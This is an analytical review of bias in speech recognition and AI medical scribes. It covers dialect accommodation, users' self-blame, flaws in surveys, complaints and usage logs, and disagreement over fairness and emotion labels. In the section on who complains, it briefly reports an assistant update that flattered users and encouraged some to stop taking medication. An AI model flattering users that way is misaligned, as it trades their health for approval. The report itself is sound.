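Accommodation means changing how one speaks in order to be understood. People often do it with each other, and usually both sides can adjust, but with a voice assistant the user does most of the adjusting.

In Atlanta, 58.1% of participants said they changed the way they spoke or code-switched (moved from one dialect to another). At the other three sites, which had more specific answer options, 72.9% said they spoke louder, 71.3% slowed down, 66.7% enunciated more and 59.7% changed their words. Across all four sites, 26.5% imitated the voice assistant.

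Some participants described this as more than a small inconvenience. One on the Gulf Coast said of Siri, "I put on my white voice when I use it", adding that they did this when they wanted an immediate response. Another said that speaking slowly and deliberately worked, but compared it to "talking to a foreigner" and felt it compromised their natural way of speaking. A third, in Tucson, reported thinking much more about how they talked than they would in daily life. Liang and Wassink connect this with research suggesting that people with two dialects may use mental effort to suppress one of them.

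Accommodation can also lower the measured error rate, because the effort users make counts in the recogniser's favour. Suppose a woman's WER is 30% in her everyday dialect and 12% in the voice she uses for machines. If an auditor tests the recogniser on commands she has recorded for a smart speaker, the result may be 12%. Liang (2026), in *Toward Equitable Speech Recognition*, argues that fairness assessments systematically understate harm when they ignore people's experiences, and this is one way that could happen. An auditor could estimate the effect by asking the same people to make the same requests twice, once as they would to a friend and once as they would to a machine.

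Recordings can also confirm that people change their speech, which a survey can't. AIP Publishing's *Machine Listening* (2024) describes research in which speakers of African American English adjusted their speaking rate and pitch to their audience.

Some accommodation has nothing to do with dialect. Mengesha and colleagues cite a study in which people lengthened their vowels after a recognition error, and point out that vowel length isn't a regional feature. Almost anybody will speak louder and more slowly after a machine gets their words wrong. The "white voice" is different because it involves hiding a dialect, which speakers of the standard dialect don't need to do.

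### "What am I doing wrong?"

Liang and Wassink found that people can know a system wasn't built for them and still blame themselves when it fails. A Navajo speaker in Tucson said of voice technology that "this is not something that was made for me". The same person described their reaction to errors as "what am I doing wrong", then added that "it's really not your fault". An Atlanta participant wrote, "I feel inadequate speaking my own first language".

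People may not hold these two attitudes at the same time. The Navajo speaker said that when the technology failed, it never occurred to them that something was wrong with it. The criticism may have come later, when an interviewer asked them to reflect. If so, knowing that speech recognition is biased wouldn't do much to protect people when it fails, which is roughly what Liang and Wassink conclude.

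Bhattacharyya and Berdahl's 2023 study of women of colour at work may help explain why some users blame themselves for recognition errors. In that study, ambiguous slights such as being overlooked tended to produce shame and self-blame, while clearer ones produced anger. Recognition errors are usually ambiguous because an assistant that replies "I didn't understand what you said" gives no reason, and the user seldom hears how often it says the same to other people. One Tucson participant wondered, "why am I the only one struggling with this".

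If this explanation is right, an assistant could reduce self-blame by removing the ambiguity. Wenzel and Kaufman suggest "blame redirection", in which the assistant explains an error without blaming the user. They drew this proposal from their interviews and design exercises. To test it, researchers would have to compare the self-esteem of users who hear such an explanation with that of users who hear an ordinary apology.

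The quotations show that self-blame happens, but not how often. Liang and Wassink write that it was most pronounced on the Gulf Coast, but they give no count. Five of the 30 people in the diary study blamed how they had spoken, and some of them may have been right, since everyone misspeaks occasionally.

### Would other speakers say the same?

Liang and Wassink didn't survey any speakers of mainstream American English, which is the biggest problem with treating their percentages as evidence of bias. If 80% of white speakers from Ohio also repeat themselves when a voice assistant fails, then the 82.8% figure is mostly evidence about voice assistants in general. Responses of "doesn't consider my background" are less likely to have this problem, because a mainstream speaker would have less reason to choose that option, but we can't know how much less without asking some.

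Wenzel's experiment provides part of the missing comparison. It found that Black and white participants reacted differently to identical errors. It doesn't cover repetition, code-switching or quitting, and it had no Native American or Caribbean participants. It also can't show that the four communities get more errors than other speakers, which audits would have to measure.

The differences between the four sites are even harder to interpret. Liang and Wassink recruited in Atlanta partly at a conference of Black engineers, in Miami Beach among students and staff at a university, and on the Gulf Coast by word of mouth. The average age ranged from 23 to 34 across the sites. They studied Atlanta first, so people there may also have been describing older products.

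The questionnaire in Atlanta also had five extra options in its list of problems, including one saying that the technology doesn't work for the speaker's accent or dialect most or all of the time. Some people may have ticked that option instead of the one about their background. Leaving Atlanta out raises the share who ticked the background option from 53.5% to 59.7%.

Even the overall figures depend on how many people the researchers surveyed in each place. Weighting each site equally would raise the share who stop using the technology from 49.8% to 54.9%. The 80% in Tucson represents 20 out of 25 people, and even if they had been a random sample, the 95% interval would run from about 61% to 91%. The survey is therefore weak evidence for Liang and Wassink's inference that speakers of Indigenous languages and varieties face particularly severe exclusion, though the inference may well be true.

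Some of the questions forced participants to express views they may not have held. When asked whether they would pay for a service that "helps in undoing bias", participants could refuse only by choosing "Not willing to pay—I feel I should be compensated". Liang and Wassink quote an Atlanta participant as insisting "I feel I should be compensated", and read this as recognition that giving voice samples is work. But those words match the option exactly, so the participant may only have ticked it. Participants who had other reasons for not paying had to tick it too.

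Another ambiguous question asked how often people "expect" voice technology to understand them, and 81% said at least 75% of the time. Liang and Wassink treat this as a high expectation that the technology fails to meet. The answers could also be predictions based on experience, in which case most participants were saying that the technology usually works.

Liang and Wassink could fairly reply that the percentages were secondary. They report them as descriptions of the people they reached, and they chose communities that other researchers had mostly ignored. A random sample of Americans would have included very few Navajo speakers, and probably none who trusted the researchers enough to talk about feeling inferior. A community advisory board in Seattle also reviewed the questions. Naming a harm in a question can also bring out experiences that people are too embarrassed to volunteer.

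People have described similar feelings about AI writing tools. In *Should AI Mimic People?* (2025), Black users reported frustration, exclusion and self-doubt when the software marked their dialect as incorrect. A badly worded question in one survey can't explain similar reports about two kinds of product, so it is fairly safe to conclude that these harms are real and take the forms people describe. It remains unclear how much more common they are among speakers of these dialects than among everyone else.

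### How self-blame hides a harm

Leading questions and selective recruitment tend to make a harm look more common than it is, while self-blame tends to make it look less common. A man who thinks he mumbled has no complaint about the recogniser, so he may well leave the box empty when a survey asks whether voice technology ignores his background.

Suppose 100 people get the same errors because of their dialect. Sixty of them blame the technology, and 80% of those tick the box. The other 40 blame themselves, and only 20% of those tick it. The survey then finds

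$$60 \times 0.8 + 40 \times 0.2 = 56$$

people who report the problem. In another group of 100 with exactly the same errors, only ten blame themselves, and the survey finds

$$90 \times 0.8 + 10 \times 0.2 = 74$$

The second group appears worse off, although the first has the same errors and more people who think less of themselves because of them.

The Gulf Coast results would fit this pattern. According to Liang and Wassink, participants there expressed the most self-blame, were the most likely to accept the failures and carry on, and were the least likely to say they stop using the technology. This could be a coincidence, since the four sites differ in many other ways, but it is a reason not to take the Gulf Coast's 36.1% as a sign that voice technology serves people better there.

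Self-blame affects people's answers less when they are asked about events than when they are asked about fault. "How many times did you have to repeat your last request?" has the same answer whether the speaker blames the recogniser or herself. Participants can record such counts in a diary on the day, along with what they wanted and whether they got it. Researchers will still miss people who have already stopped using the product, and those people no longer appear in its usage data either.

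## What can ratings, complaints and usage data add?

A company that runs a voice assistant or dictation service gathers evidence about its users without recruiting anyone. People rate the product, complain, correct its transcripts, repeat their requests and stop using it. Once the company has software to store this data, adding another thousand users costs almost nothing, whereas researchers running a diary study have to find and pay every participant. The data also cover months of ordinary use and enough people to include rare failures that a study of 30 would probably miss.

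| Signal | What it records | Other possible causes |
|---|---|---|
| Star rating | How a user felt about the whole product | Price, delays, a dislike of the voice |
| Complaint | A problem that someone thought worth reporting | A fault unrelated to speech |
| Correction | Text that a user changed | A change of mind, or a preferred style |
| Repeated request | A second attempt soon after the first | Wanting the same thing again |
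| Abandonment | A user giving up on a task or the product | Losing interest, or buying a different phone |

Users mark down some kinds of failure more than others. In *Different Types of Voice User Interface Failures May Cause Different Degrees of Frustration* (2020), people seemed fairly tolerant of what they took to be recognition errors and more frustrated by failures with no apparent reason. The comparison covers only three tasks, but it suggests that a star rating could hide many misheard words.

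Corrections relate more directly to the transcript, but they aren't a count of recognition errors either. According to *Clinicians' rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes*, clinicians also edit drafts for legal reasons and to fit the norms of their specialty.

Smart speakers give developers even less evidence of user satisfaction. Hashemi, Williams and colleagues (2018) point out in *Measuring User Satisfaction on Smart Speaker Intelligent Assistants* that developers usually infer satisfaction from clicks and scrolling, which a speaker doesn't have. A log may show that someone asked for the weather and got a reply, but not that the reply was for the wrong town.

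For *Situated Understanding of Errors in Older Adults' Interactions with Voice Assistants* (2024), researchers placed 15 smart speakers with older adults for four weeks each and matched audio recordings to Amazon's logs. They labelled 2,552 exchanges by hand, noting any error and whether the person repeated the request, clarified it or moved on. In the log, a user who moves on after a bad answer can look the same as a satisfied one. Telling them apart takes human work, which removes much of the cost advantage of usage data.

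### When badly served users leave

About half of the people Liang and Wassink surveyed said they stop using the technology when they have problems with it. If they stop for good, the remaining users will seem better served than the original group was.

Suppose 1,000 people in each of two groups start using an assistant, which serves 10% of group A and 40% of group B badly. In both groups, 80% of the badly served people quit and everyone else stays:

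| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Started | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Badly served | 100 (10%) | 400 (40%) |
| Quit | 80 | 320 |
| Still using it | 920 | 680 |
| Badly served among those still using it | 20 (2.2%) | 80 (11.8%) |

The gap shrinks from 30 points to under 10, although the assistant hasn't changed. The ratio rises from 4 to about 5.4, so a company that used the ratio instead of the difference would report that inequality had grown. The share of badly served users across both groups falls from 25% to about 6%, which could look like a large improvement in the product.

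If badly served people quit at different rates in the two groups, the ranking of the groups can even reverse. Suppose only half of the badly served people in group A quit, perhaps because the rest need the assistant for work, while 95% of those in group B quit. Then 50 of the remaining 950 users in group A are badly served (5.3%), compared with 20 of the remaining 620 in group B (3.2%), so group B appears to get better service.

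A company can reduce this problem by following everyone who signed up. In the first example, it would see that it had lost 8% of group A and 32% of group B. It would still have to find out why they left, and it would know nothing about people who tried a friend's assistant and decided not to buy one.

### When users adapt

People who keep using a speech system that serves them badly often adapt their speech, which makes the usage logs look better, just as it can lower a measured error rate. Suppose a woman repeats 25 of every 100 requests in her first month and only 10 in her sixth, because she has learned to slow down and avoid certain words. The log shows that she repeats herself less, but not that she changed how she speaks.

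To check whether a recogniser has improved for a user, developers could run the user's early recordings through the current version. If it still gets them wrong, any improvement in that user's results probably came from the user changing how they speak. Developers would need to follow the same users over time, because average results also improve when badly served people leave. They would also need to have kept the recordings, which some users may not want.

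### Who complains

An AI scribe is software that listens to a medical consultation and drafts the clinician's notes. Dai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes*, studied comments that doctors in a large American hospital system sent from within one such product, Abridge. The data covered 470 doctors and 50,123 visits over 16 months but included only 467 comments, fewer than one per hundred visits. One doctor sent 151 of them, and 415 sent none.

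The researchers set aside 77 comments that didn't concern safety and sorted the other 390 by topic. The largest group, with 72 comments, was about wrong drug names, doses and instructions. The next largest, with 67, was about sleep medicine. That seems to be because one sleep specialist wrote a great many comments, so it doesn't show that the scribe was especially bad at sleep medicine.

Doctors may also correct an error without reporting it. *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) tested three commercial scribes on 142 consultations, some real and some scripted, and used AI models to try to refute each suspected error. It put the failure rate at 24.8% across 565 notes, excluding invented identities and dates. If a quarter of the notes in the hospital system were also faulty, that would be about 12,500 notes, and the 390 comments would cover at most about 3% of them. This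 estimate is rough because the products and consultations may differ a lot.

Unequal readiness to complain is a bigger problem when an auditor compares groups. Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025), in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, suggest comparing a group's share of the complaints with its share of the users. Their argument implies that

$$\text{relative risk} = \frac{\text{share of complaints}}{\text{share of users}} \div \frac{\text{complaints per harm in the group}}{\text{complaints per harm overall}}$$

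Here, a group's relative risk is how often its members suffer a harm compared with the average user. Suppose a group makes up 20% of users and sends 35% of complaints, a ratio of 1.75. If an auditor can be confident that its members send at most 1.25 times as many complaints per harm as the average user, the group's relative risk must be at least 1.4 (1.75 ÷ 1.25).

Now suppose the group sends 20% of the complaints, the same as its share of users, but its members are half as likely as other users to complain about a failure. Its relative risk of failure is then 2. This could easily happen in a group whose members tend to blame their own speech, so a proportionate share of complaints is weak evidence of equal service.

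Complaints alone can't show how likely a group is to complain when something goes wrong. A company could estimate this by checking a random sample of conversations for failures and counting how many led to a complaint. Dai, Gradu and colleagues tried their method on mortgage decisions and vaccine side effects, where it identified groups that researchers already knew to be worse off. They didn't test it on speech products.

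Problems that make good posts attract more public complaints. Dai, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, give the example of an April 2025 update to ChatGPT that flattered users and encouraged some to stop taking their medication. OpenAI withdrew it after about a week of online complaints. The fault seemed to affect everybody and was easy to illustrate with funny or alarming screenshots. An assistant that mishears speakers of one regional dialect affects fewer people and is much less likely to attract such attention.

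### Logs without group labels

To compare groups, a company has to know which users belong to which group. A log of requests doesn't normally include the speaker's race, dialect or disability. The company could ask, but people would be giving these details to a firm that may also hold recordings from their homes. Those who trust the company least might refuse, and its system may work worst for those same people.

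Guessing the group from the voice avoids the question but labels people without their consent. It also introduces errors. Suppose two groups of equal size are badly served at rates of 10% and 40%, and a program puts 20% of each group in the wrong one. The measured rates are then

$$0.8 \times 10\% + 0.2 \times 40\% = 16\%, \qquad 0.8 \times 40\% + 0.2 \times 10\% = 34\%$$

The labelling errors shrink the 30-point gap to 18 points, assuming they are unrelated to how well the assistant serves people. If the program mostly recognises strong accents, and the assistant handles those worst, the measured gap could instead be larger than the true one.

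A company could ask volunteers to share both their recordings and their group for a limited time. This would protect privacy better, but volunteers may not be typical users.

### Estimating experience from the voice

If people sound different when a conversation goes badly, software might estimate their experience without a questionnaire. *Beyond Words* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 49 native English speakers, who each talked to three versions of an assistant. The best version replied without added delay, spoke clearly and repaired its mistakes. The middle one paused for 4.5 seconds and had background noise. The worst paused for nine seconds, sounded irritable and kept cutting out. After each conversation, participants filled in a questionnaire, which the researchers used to class the experience as positive, neutral or negative.

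People's voices tended to be noisier and less steady in negative conversations, but the effects were small. The researchers measured them with epsilon squared, which runs from about 0 (the classes don't differ) to 1 (the classes account for all the variation). Epsilon squared was mostly between 0.03 and 0.09 for features of the voice itself. It reached 0.20 for variety of vocabulary, which is the number of different words divided by the total. That ratio tends to fall as people say more, and the negative conversations lasted longer, so length may explain some of this effect.

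The strongest correlations between single voice features and ratings of trust, satisfaction and attractiveness were only about −0.20 to −0.26. None remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

A program that combined many features chose the right class about 76% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. But the classes closely followed the version of the assistant. According to the published ratings, someone who ignored the voices and always answered "positive" for the best version, "neutral" for the middle one and "negative" for the worst would have been right 124 times out of 147 (84%). The program may therefore have partly detected the effects of the delays, such as longer conversations, instead of how people felt. A better test would be whether it can tell satisfied from dissatisfied users of the same version.

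Ma and colleagues found no reliable gender differences in the ratings or in how voices changed with experience. They call this comparison exploratory and urge caution because it included only about 20 women and 29 men. They did not compare accents or dialects, and nobody in the study was over 50.

For an audit of bias, those missing comparisons matter more than overall accuracy. Such a program might always label a person with a speech disorder as strained, and it might label someone angry for speaking loudly to be understood. Ma and colleagues recommend tracking changes in each person's voice instead of using a fixed threshold. That should help, but if the assistant has always misrecognized someone's speech, there are no good conversations to use as a baseline.

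### Monitoring medical scribes

Koenecke, Nunez and colleagues (2026), in *Perspective: Listening to Users when Auditing Medical AI Scribes*, call for scribes to be audited much as medical devices are monitored after they go on sale. Scribes are already used in millions of visits. The researchers argue that the risks fall disproportionately on some patients, including those with speech disorders or psychiatric illnesses. They want recordings that represent real patients and clinicians, measures beyond word error rate (WER), and research into what both groups need.

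Regulators monitor drugs in a similar way after approval, because trials can miss rare harms and may include few patients of a particular kind. Tests of scribes have the same limits, and developers can also change the software after a hospital has tested it. Dai, Raji and colleagues describe how this monitoring worked for COVID-19 vaccines. Doctors first noticed individual cases of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart. Researchers later analysed the collected reports and found that the raised risk seemed to be limited to younger men.

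Maxim Topaz, a health informatics researcher, told Medical Economics (2025) that American scribes usually escape this kind of oversight because regulators treat them as administrative tools. Topaz advises hospitals to keep asking patients whether the notes reflect what they discussed.

Clinicians and patients are likely to notice different errors. A clinician knows what a note should contain and can compare many consultations. Van Linschoten, van Loon and colleagues (2026) followed 12 Dutch family doctors in *Ambient scribe in general practice*. The doctors found that summaries tended to be worse for patients who switched between languages, a pattern that a single patient could hardly have spotted. Patients, though, know what they meant and what has happened to them, so they may notice a missing symptom that a busy doctor has forgotten.

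But patients have fewer chances to notice errors. Most of the 48 patients the Dutch researchers interviewed had not noticed the scribe during the visit, and patients who read their notes later may see only the version the doctor has corrected. The researchers also excluded a few people, some because of a language barrier, so patients with the poorest summaries may have been among the least likely to be interviewed.

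Counting clinicians' reports of "bias" may also fail to measure unfairness between speaker groups, because clinicians may mean something else by the word. In *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology*, 16% of surveyed staff reported bias in a scribe's output, but they were describing a tendency to favour certain diagnoses.

### Results by speaker group

Very little published evidence from deployed speech products compares speaker groups. The survey *Voice Agents* (2026) found limited evidence on equity over time or for people who belong to several disadvantaged groups. According to *Beyond Time Saved*, most published evaluations of scribes have covered mainly English-speaking patients in straightforward visits.

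*Patient perspectives on clinicians' use of ambient AI scribes* (Shah, Murtagh and colleagues, 2026) reports results by race from a survey of 2,202 patients at Stanford Health Care after visits with a scribe. Among respondents, 86% of Asian, 78% of Black and 74% of white patients rated the scribe helpful. These ratings don't show that the scribe was least accurate for white patients, because the survey didn't cover accuracy. It also went only to English speakers, and the response rate is unknown. The figure for Black patients comes from about 80 people, so its 95% interval runs from roughly 69% to 87%.

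Usage data can at least show who gets the technology. *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden* covers 10,344 emergency visits, of which 18.2% involved a scribe. Patients in those visits were slightly younger, with a median age of 38 compared with 41. This difference may have arisen because older patients came in with different problems. But if doctors were switching the scribe off for people it often misheard, its remaining notes would look more accurate, just as an assistant's ratings improve when badly served users quit.

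## Do people agree on which differences are unfair?

How far people agree matters if their judgement is to replace the missing ground truth about bias. Most of the research concerns algorithms that help decide on bail, jobs or medical treatment. None of these experiments covered speech recognisers, but they give some idea of which kinds of unequal treatment people agree about, and why they disagree about others.

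### Picking the more discriminatory algorithm

In *Mathematical Notions vs. Human Perception of Fairness*, Srivastava, Heidari and Krause (2019) looked for the formal criterion that best matches ordinary people's sense of fairness. They recruited 100 people online for a scenario about predicting crime and 100 for one about predicting skin cancer. Each question showed the race, gender and true outcome of ten imaginary people, along with predictions about them from two equally accurate algorithms. Participants picked the algorithm they considered more discriminatory. A program chose each question based on the participant's earlier answers, so it could usually identify their criterion within 20 questions.

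Demographic parity, which requires equal rates of positive predictions, fitted the judgements of 80% of participants in the crime scenario and 73% in the cancer scenario. No other criterion fitted more than 4%. The results varied little by gender, age, education, race or politics. However, only 19% of participants were conservative, so the study could easily have missed a political difference.

This apparent agreement may partly reflect how easy demographic parity is to apply. Participants could check it by counting predictions, without looking at who had actually reoffended. *Effort-aware Fairness* (2025) similarly avoids asking people about groups because few can work out group percentages in their heads. Srivastava and colleagues did the calculations for a smaller sample of participants. Demographic parity still fitted 17 of 20 people in the crime scenario, but only 9 of 20 in the cancer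 scenario, which is not a majority, although they report one.

Studies using other methods got different results. In *I think this is fair* (2025), people without AI expertise could combine several measures, and many chose ones that compare individuals instead of groups. The paper describes demographic parity as more of an experts' choice. *Towards Multi-Stakeholder Evaluation of ML Models* (2025) sorted crowd workers into five clusters by the measures they preferred for a job-matching system. Two clusters had no particular preference among the fairness measures, and only one favoured disparate impact, which is closely related to demographic parity.

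### Do higher stakes change the answer?

Srivastava and colleagues also asked people to choose between three algorithms with different balances of accuracy and equality. People gave accuracy more weight when the algorithm predicted skin cancer than when it predicted how bad someone's flu would be. But someone could have rejected the most equal algorithm for women's sake, because it was less accurate for them too. It was right for 86% of men and 86% of women, while the most accurate algorithm was right for 99% of men and 89% of women.

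Bosri, Lorimer and colleagues (2026), in *People can change, and patterns can be broken*, surveyed 777 Americans about prison sentences, mortgages, health insurance and hiring. When fairness conflicted with accuracy, most people put accuracy first, from 68% for hiring to 80% for prison sentences. However, the researchers described the bias as favouring brunettes. Brunettes have no particular history of privilege in courts or banks, so participants may have seen the bias as an odd glitch. Participants could also avoid this preference for brown hair only by accepting "highly incorrect" results.

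Other answers depended heavily on the setting. When fairness conflicted with keeping secret whose data had trained the system, 76% of respondents chose fairness for hiring but only 40% did for mortgages. About 76% found it acceptable for a person to assess job applicants, and 44% found it acceptable for an algorithm to do so. For insurance, the two figures were almost equal.

### Beliefs about the cause of a gap

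People may judge the same gap differently depending on what they think caused it. In *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems*, Tong, Jung and colleagues (2026) asked 85 people about an imaginary cancer detector. In one question, a model trained only on Race A was 88% accurate and a model trained only on Race B was 78% accurate. Participants rated the fairness of three final systems: one with 88% accuracy for both races, one with 83% for both, and one that kept the original gap.

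Participants preferred equal accuracy in the final system when the separate models were equally accurate, but when the models differed, participants tended to judge the system that kept the difference as fairer. This preference is strange because the system with 88% accuracy for both races is better for Race B and no worse for Race A. Participants may have been judging which result was realistic, and many probably had views on that because Tong and colleagues recruited them largely through a computer-science department and data-science groups.

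Tong and colleagues conclude that people accept a gap more readily when it comes from the difficulty of the task than from unbalanced data. Yet they report in their abstract that participants especially favoured keeping gaps that matched the imbalance in the data, which seems to contradict that conclusion. The distinction would still matter for speech. People might excuse more errors for a speaker whose illness makes him hard for his own family to understand, but object to the same errors for a dialect that the developers neglected to record.

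Grgić-Hlača, Gummadi and colleagues (2018), in *Human Perceptions of Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, examined how much of people's disagreement is about facts. They asked 576 Americans whether COMPAS, the program that predicts reoffending, could fairly use ten kinds of information in bail decisions. These are some of the answers from the 196 experienced online workers in the sample, leaving out neutral ones:

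| Information about the defendant | Fair to use | Unfair to use |
|---|---|---|
| Current charges | 95% | 3% |
| Own criminal history | 94% | 3% |
| Substance abuse | 68% | 24% |
| Personality | 46% | 44% |
| Attitudes to crime | 40% | 51% |
| Education and behaviour at school | 21% | 71% |

Participants also rated each kind of information on eight properties, such as whether it is reliable, relevant or private, and whether it causes people to break the terms of their bail. They disagreed most on the questions about causes. Yet a single formula correctly predicted people's verdicts on fairness from their own ratings 88% of the time, compared with about 72% for always guessing the majority's verdict on each kind of information. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues infer that people reason about fairness in similar ways and mostly disagree about the facts.

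That would be encouraging, because evidence can settle factual disagreements. But the same people reported both their beliefs and their judgements of fairness. Someone who dislikes the idea of judging defendants by their school grades might call the grades irrelevant and unreliable because of that dislike. A better test would be to give people new information and see whether their judgements change.

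*Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with 1,193 Americans, one on hiring and one on bail. The researchers told some participants that decisions in that field had long favoured certain groups and marginalised others. This made no significant difference to how people rated any of the algorithms.

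Whatever their politics or race, participants tended to approve of an algorithm that treated all groups alike and to disapprove of one that favoured historically privileged groups. They split over an "affirmative" algorithm, which favoured historically marginalised groups. In the hiring experiment, liberals trusted and supported it more than conservatives did. In the bail experiment, white participants rated it lower than other participants did. These splits were small compared with the overall preference for equal treatment, and neither was significant in both experiments. Participants also disagreed about which groups were marginalised.

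This suggests that most people would condemn a speech recognition company for deliberately neglecting Black speakers, but they might disagree about whether it should spend extra money on recording them. The issue might be less divisive because improving recognition for one group needn't worsen it for another. However, people disagreed about bail even though granting it to one defendant doesn't require denying it to another.

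### Harmful answers from chatbots

Groups can also disagree about whether an AI system's output is harmful. In *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023), 123 Americans of different ages and ethnic groups each judged the same 350 conversations, in which someone tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe answer. Most datasets of this kind have only three to five raters per conversation.

The groups differed in how much their members agreed with each other, but which group agreed most depended on the statistic. Latine raters scored highest on a standard measure of reliability, while white raters had the largest share giving the most popular answer. Aroyo and colleagues also cite earlier work in which Black and LGBTQ raters gave significantly different toxicity ratings from raters who belonged to neither group.

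The crowd's majority disagreed with a safety expert on 34% of the conversations. In 30% the expert said "unsafe" and the majority said "safe", and in 4% the reverse. Whether the chatbot counts as safe therefore depends heavily on whose answers a developer uses.

Aroyo and colleagues dropped 19 raters for poor work, such as answering suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. Their published counts imply that they dropped 14 of the 61 men but five of the 62 women. The men may have been more careless, but a sincere rater who thought every conversation was harmless would also give them all the same label. Aroyo and colleagues acknowledge that they can't yet reliably separate sincere disagreement from error.

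Researchers can record such disagreement. *A Standardized Machine-readable Dataset Documentation Format for Responsible AI* (2024) uses DICES to show how a dataset can include its raters' demographics, so that later users know whose opinions they are relying on. Researchers can also treat one group's answers as correct, as some have done in work on emotion.

### When ratings become the answer key

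Speech emotion recognition software predicts from a recording whether the speaker is angry, sad or happy. To train and test the software, developers need an emotion label for each recording. The label can be the emotion an actor was told to perform, the emotion listeners hear, or the emotion the speaker reports feeling.

Giordano, Giacomelli and colleagues (2026), in *Label Authority in Speech Emotion Recognition*, compared the emotions actors were told to express with the emotions listeners heard in 6,902 Italian recordings. The actors expressed one of seven emotions in each recording, and five listeners judged it. Individual listeners named the intended emotion 66% of the time, and the most common of the five answers matched it 79% of the time. Listeners often confused fear with sadness, and joy with surprise.

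If three listeners hear joy and two hear surprise, conventional labelling keeps only "joy" and discards the other two answers. When votes tied, the researchers used whichever emotion came first in a fixed list. They also trained models on the full spread of votes. These models predicted much the same emotions as models trained on single labels, but their probabilities were closer to the listeners' actual answers, especially for ambiguous recordings.

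Listeners' answers may also depend on who is speaking. In *Computational emotion analysis with multimodal LLMs* (2025), human raters scored women's recordings as more emotionally intense than men's, and the difference remained after adjusting for the emotion and intensity the actors were performing. AI models also tended to score women's recordings as more intense. The paper considers the possibility that the women really did act more intensely.

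Written descriptions make it easier to check raters against a known emotion. *Automatic Classifiers Underdetect Emotions Expressed by Men* (2026) examines 1,001 descriptions of emotional events, with the emotion word removed. Raters chose the wrong emotion for 27.8% of men's descriptions and 23.6% of women's. Taking the majority of five answers lowered the error rates to 23.4% and 18.2%, but the gap between men and women grew slightly, from 4.2 to 5.2 points.

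The rater's background can also matter. In *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger*, Dorn, Chance and colleagues (2025) collected emotion labels for 875 tweets from three African American raters who spoke African American English and nine raters who didn't speak it. Swearing influenced the non-speakers' labels more. For tweets with many features of the dialect, Dorn and colleagues used only the three speakers' labels. By those labels, a popular program called SpanEmo detected anger in 60% of the non-angry dialect tweets, compared with 25% of the other non-angry tweets. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the labels for the other tweets came from all the raters. Three people also can't represent a whole community, as Dorn and colleagues acknowledge.

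An equalised-odds test can't detect this kind of bias if it uses the biased labels as the correct answers. Suppose raters hear 100 calm speakers from each of two groups and wrongly label five from group A and 20 from group B as angry. A program that copies the raters perfectly will have no errors when scored against their labels, so it passes the test even though it calls calm speakers from group B angry four times as often as those from group A.

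An imperfect program can pass too. Let $e_g$ be the share of calm speakers in group $g$ whom raters mislabel as angry. The program calls a recording angry with probability $t$ if the raters labelled it angry and $f$ if they didn't. If $t$ and $f$ are the same for both groups and depend only on the raters' label, then

$$\text{share of calm speakers called angry} = f + e_g\,(t - f)$$

With $t$ at 0.9 and $f$ at 0.1, this comes to 14% for group A and 26% for group B.

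Lin and colleagues therefore add a condition on the labels themselves: people with the same emotion should have the same chance of getting each label, whatever their group. Checking this requires evidence of the emotion other than the labels, such as the actors' instructions or the speakers' own reports. But actors can be unconvincing, and people can misreport their feelings.

The right label also depends on the purpose. Listeners' answers would be a suitable reference for a drama teacher who wants to know what an audience hears, but a poor one for a program meant to detect how a patient actually feels.

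### Noise, information and values

Some disagreement between raters is noise. *Revisiting Modeling and Evaluation Approaches in Speech Emotion Recognition* (2025) lists a lack of interest in labelling accurately as one cause, and even careful raters can waver between fear and sadness. Averaging or voting works well against noise. If five raters choose independently between two labels, and each has a 70% chance of being right, the majority will be right 84% of the time.

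Raters may also disagree because some of them know more than others. Suppose most raters don't know a dialect, and each has a 40% chance of labelling a sentence correctly. A majority vote of five such raters will be right 32% of the time, so voting makes the result worse. Averaging can help if people err in different directions, but even then it may not help much. In *EMOVOME* (2024), combining experts' and non-experts' labels for voice messages reduced some of each group's biases but increased other mistakes.

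When people disagree about values, there may be no mistake for averaging to correct. Two people may agree about every fact, yet one may think that past injustice justifies favouring a group while the other thinks that nothing does. If half of a panel rates an affirmative algorithm 6 out of 6 for fairness and the other half rates it 0, the average of 3 describes nobody's opinion. It could still be a reasonable compromise, but the panel would have to agree to treat it as one. Ren and colleagues also warn that an average can hide differences between groups and follow the majority.

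Researchers can partly separate these causes by asking people the same question twice, then giving them relevant facts and asking again. If people answer differently the second time, their answers are probably somewhat noisy. If their answers change after they learn the facts, some of the disagreement probably came from missing information. Any remaining disagreement may be about values, but people may also not believe what they were told, which could be why Lima and colleagues' explanation of past injustice had no effect.

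### Whose judgement should count?

The best argument for asking the general public is that rules about speech systems apply to everyone, so everyone should have some say in them. But *Where Is the Normative Proof?* (2020) points out that using public opinion as a "ground truth" for fairness assumes that people are good judges of what is fair. If a recogniser works perfectly for the majority, they might not mind that it fails a minority. People may also have the facts wrong. *Bridging Formal and Perceived Fairness* (2026) notes that their mental models of AI systems are often incomplete or inaccurate. And researchers have asked only part of the world's public. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025) cites a review of 58 studies whose data on perceived fairness came almost exclusively from Western democracies.

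The people a system serves badly know more about how its failures affect people. A woman who has to put on another accent to phone her bank can explain why this is worse than an ordinary delay. The most serious objection to relying on such judgements is that people adapt to poor treatment. If machines have failed to recognise her speech all her life, she may stop expecting better and no longer call it unfair. Some users even blame themselves. Because of this adaptation, which philosophers call an adaptive preference, contentment isn't proof of fairness, but that is no reason to dismiss the complaints people do make. Self-interest can also distort judgements. Tong and colleagues cite research in which people rated algorithms as fairer when the decisions favoured them, which would apply to well-served users too.

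Experts can notice things most people would miss. A linguist can tell when a transcript has changed the meaning of a dialect sentence, and an engineer can estimate how much it would cost to halve a gap. But knowing the cost doesn't make someone an authority on whether the speakers are owed the improvement. Experts may also have a stake in the answer. The DICES experts worked in-house and defined the guidelines for raters, so their labels may partly measure whether a conversation broke the company's rules.

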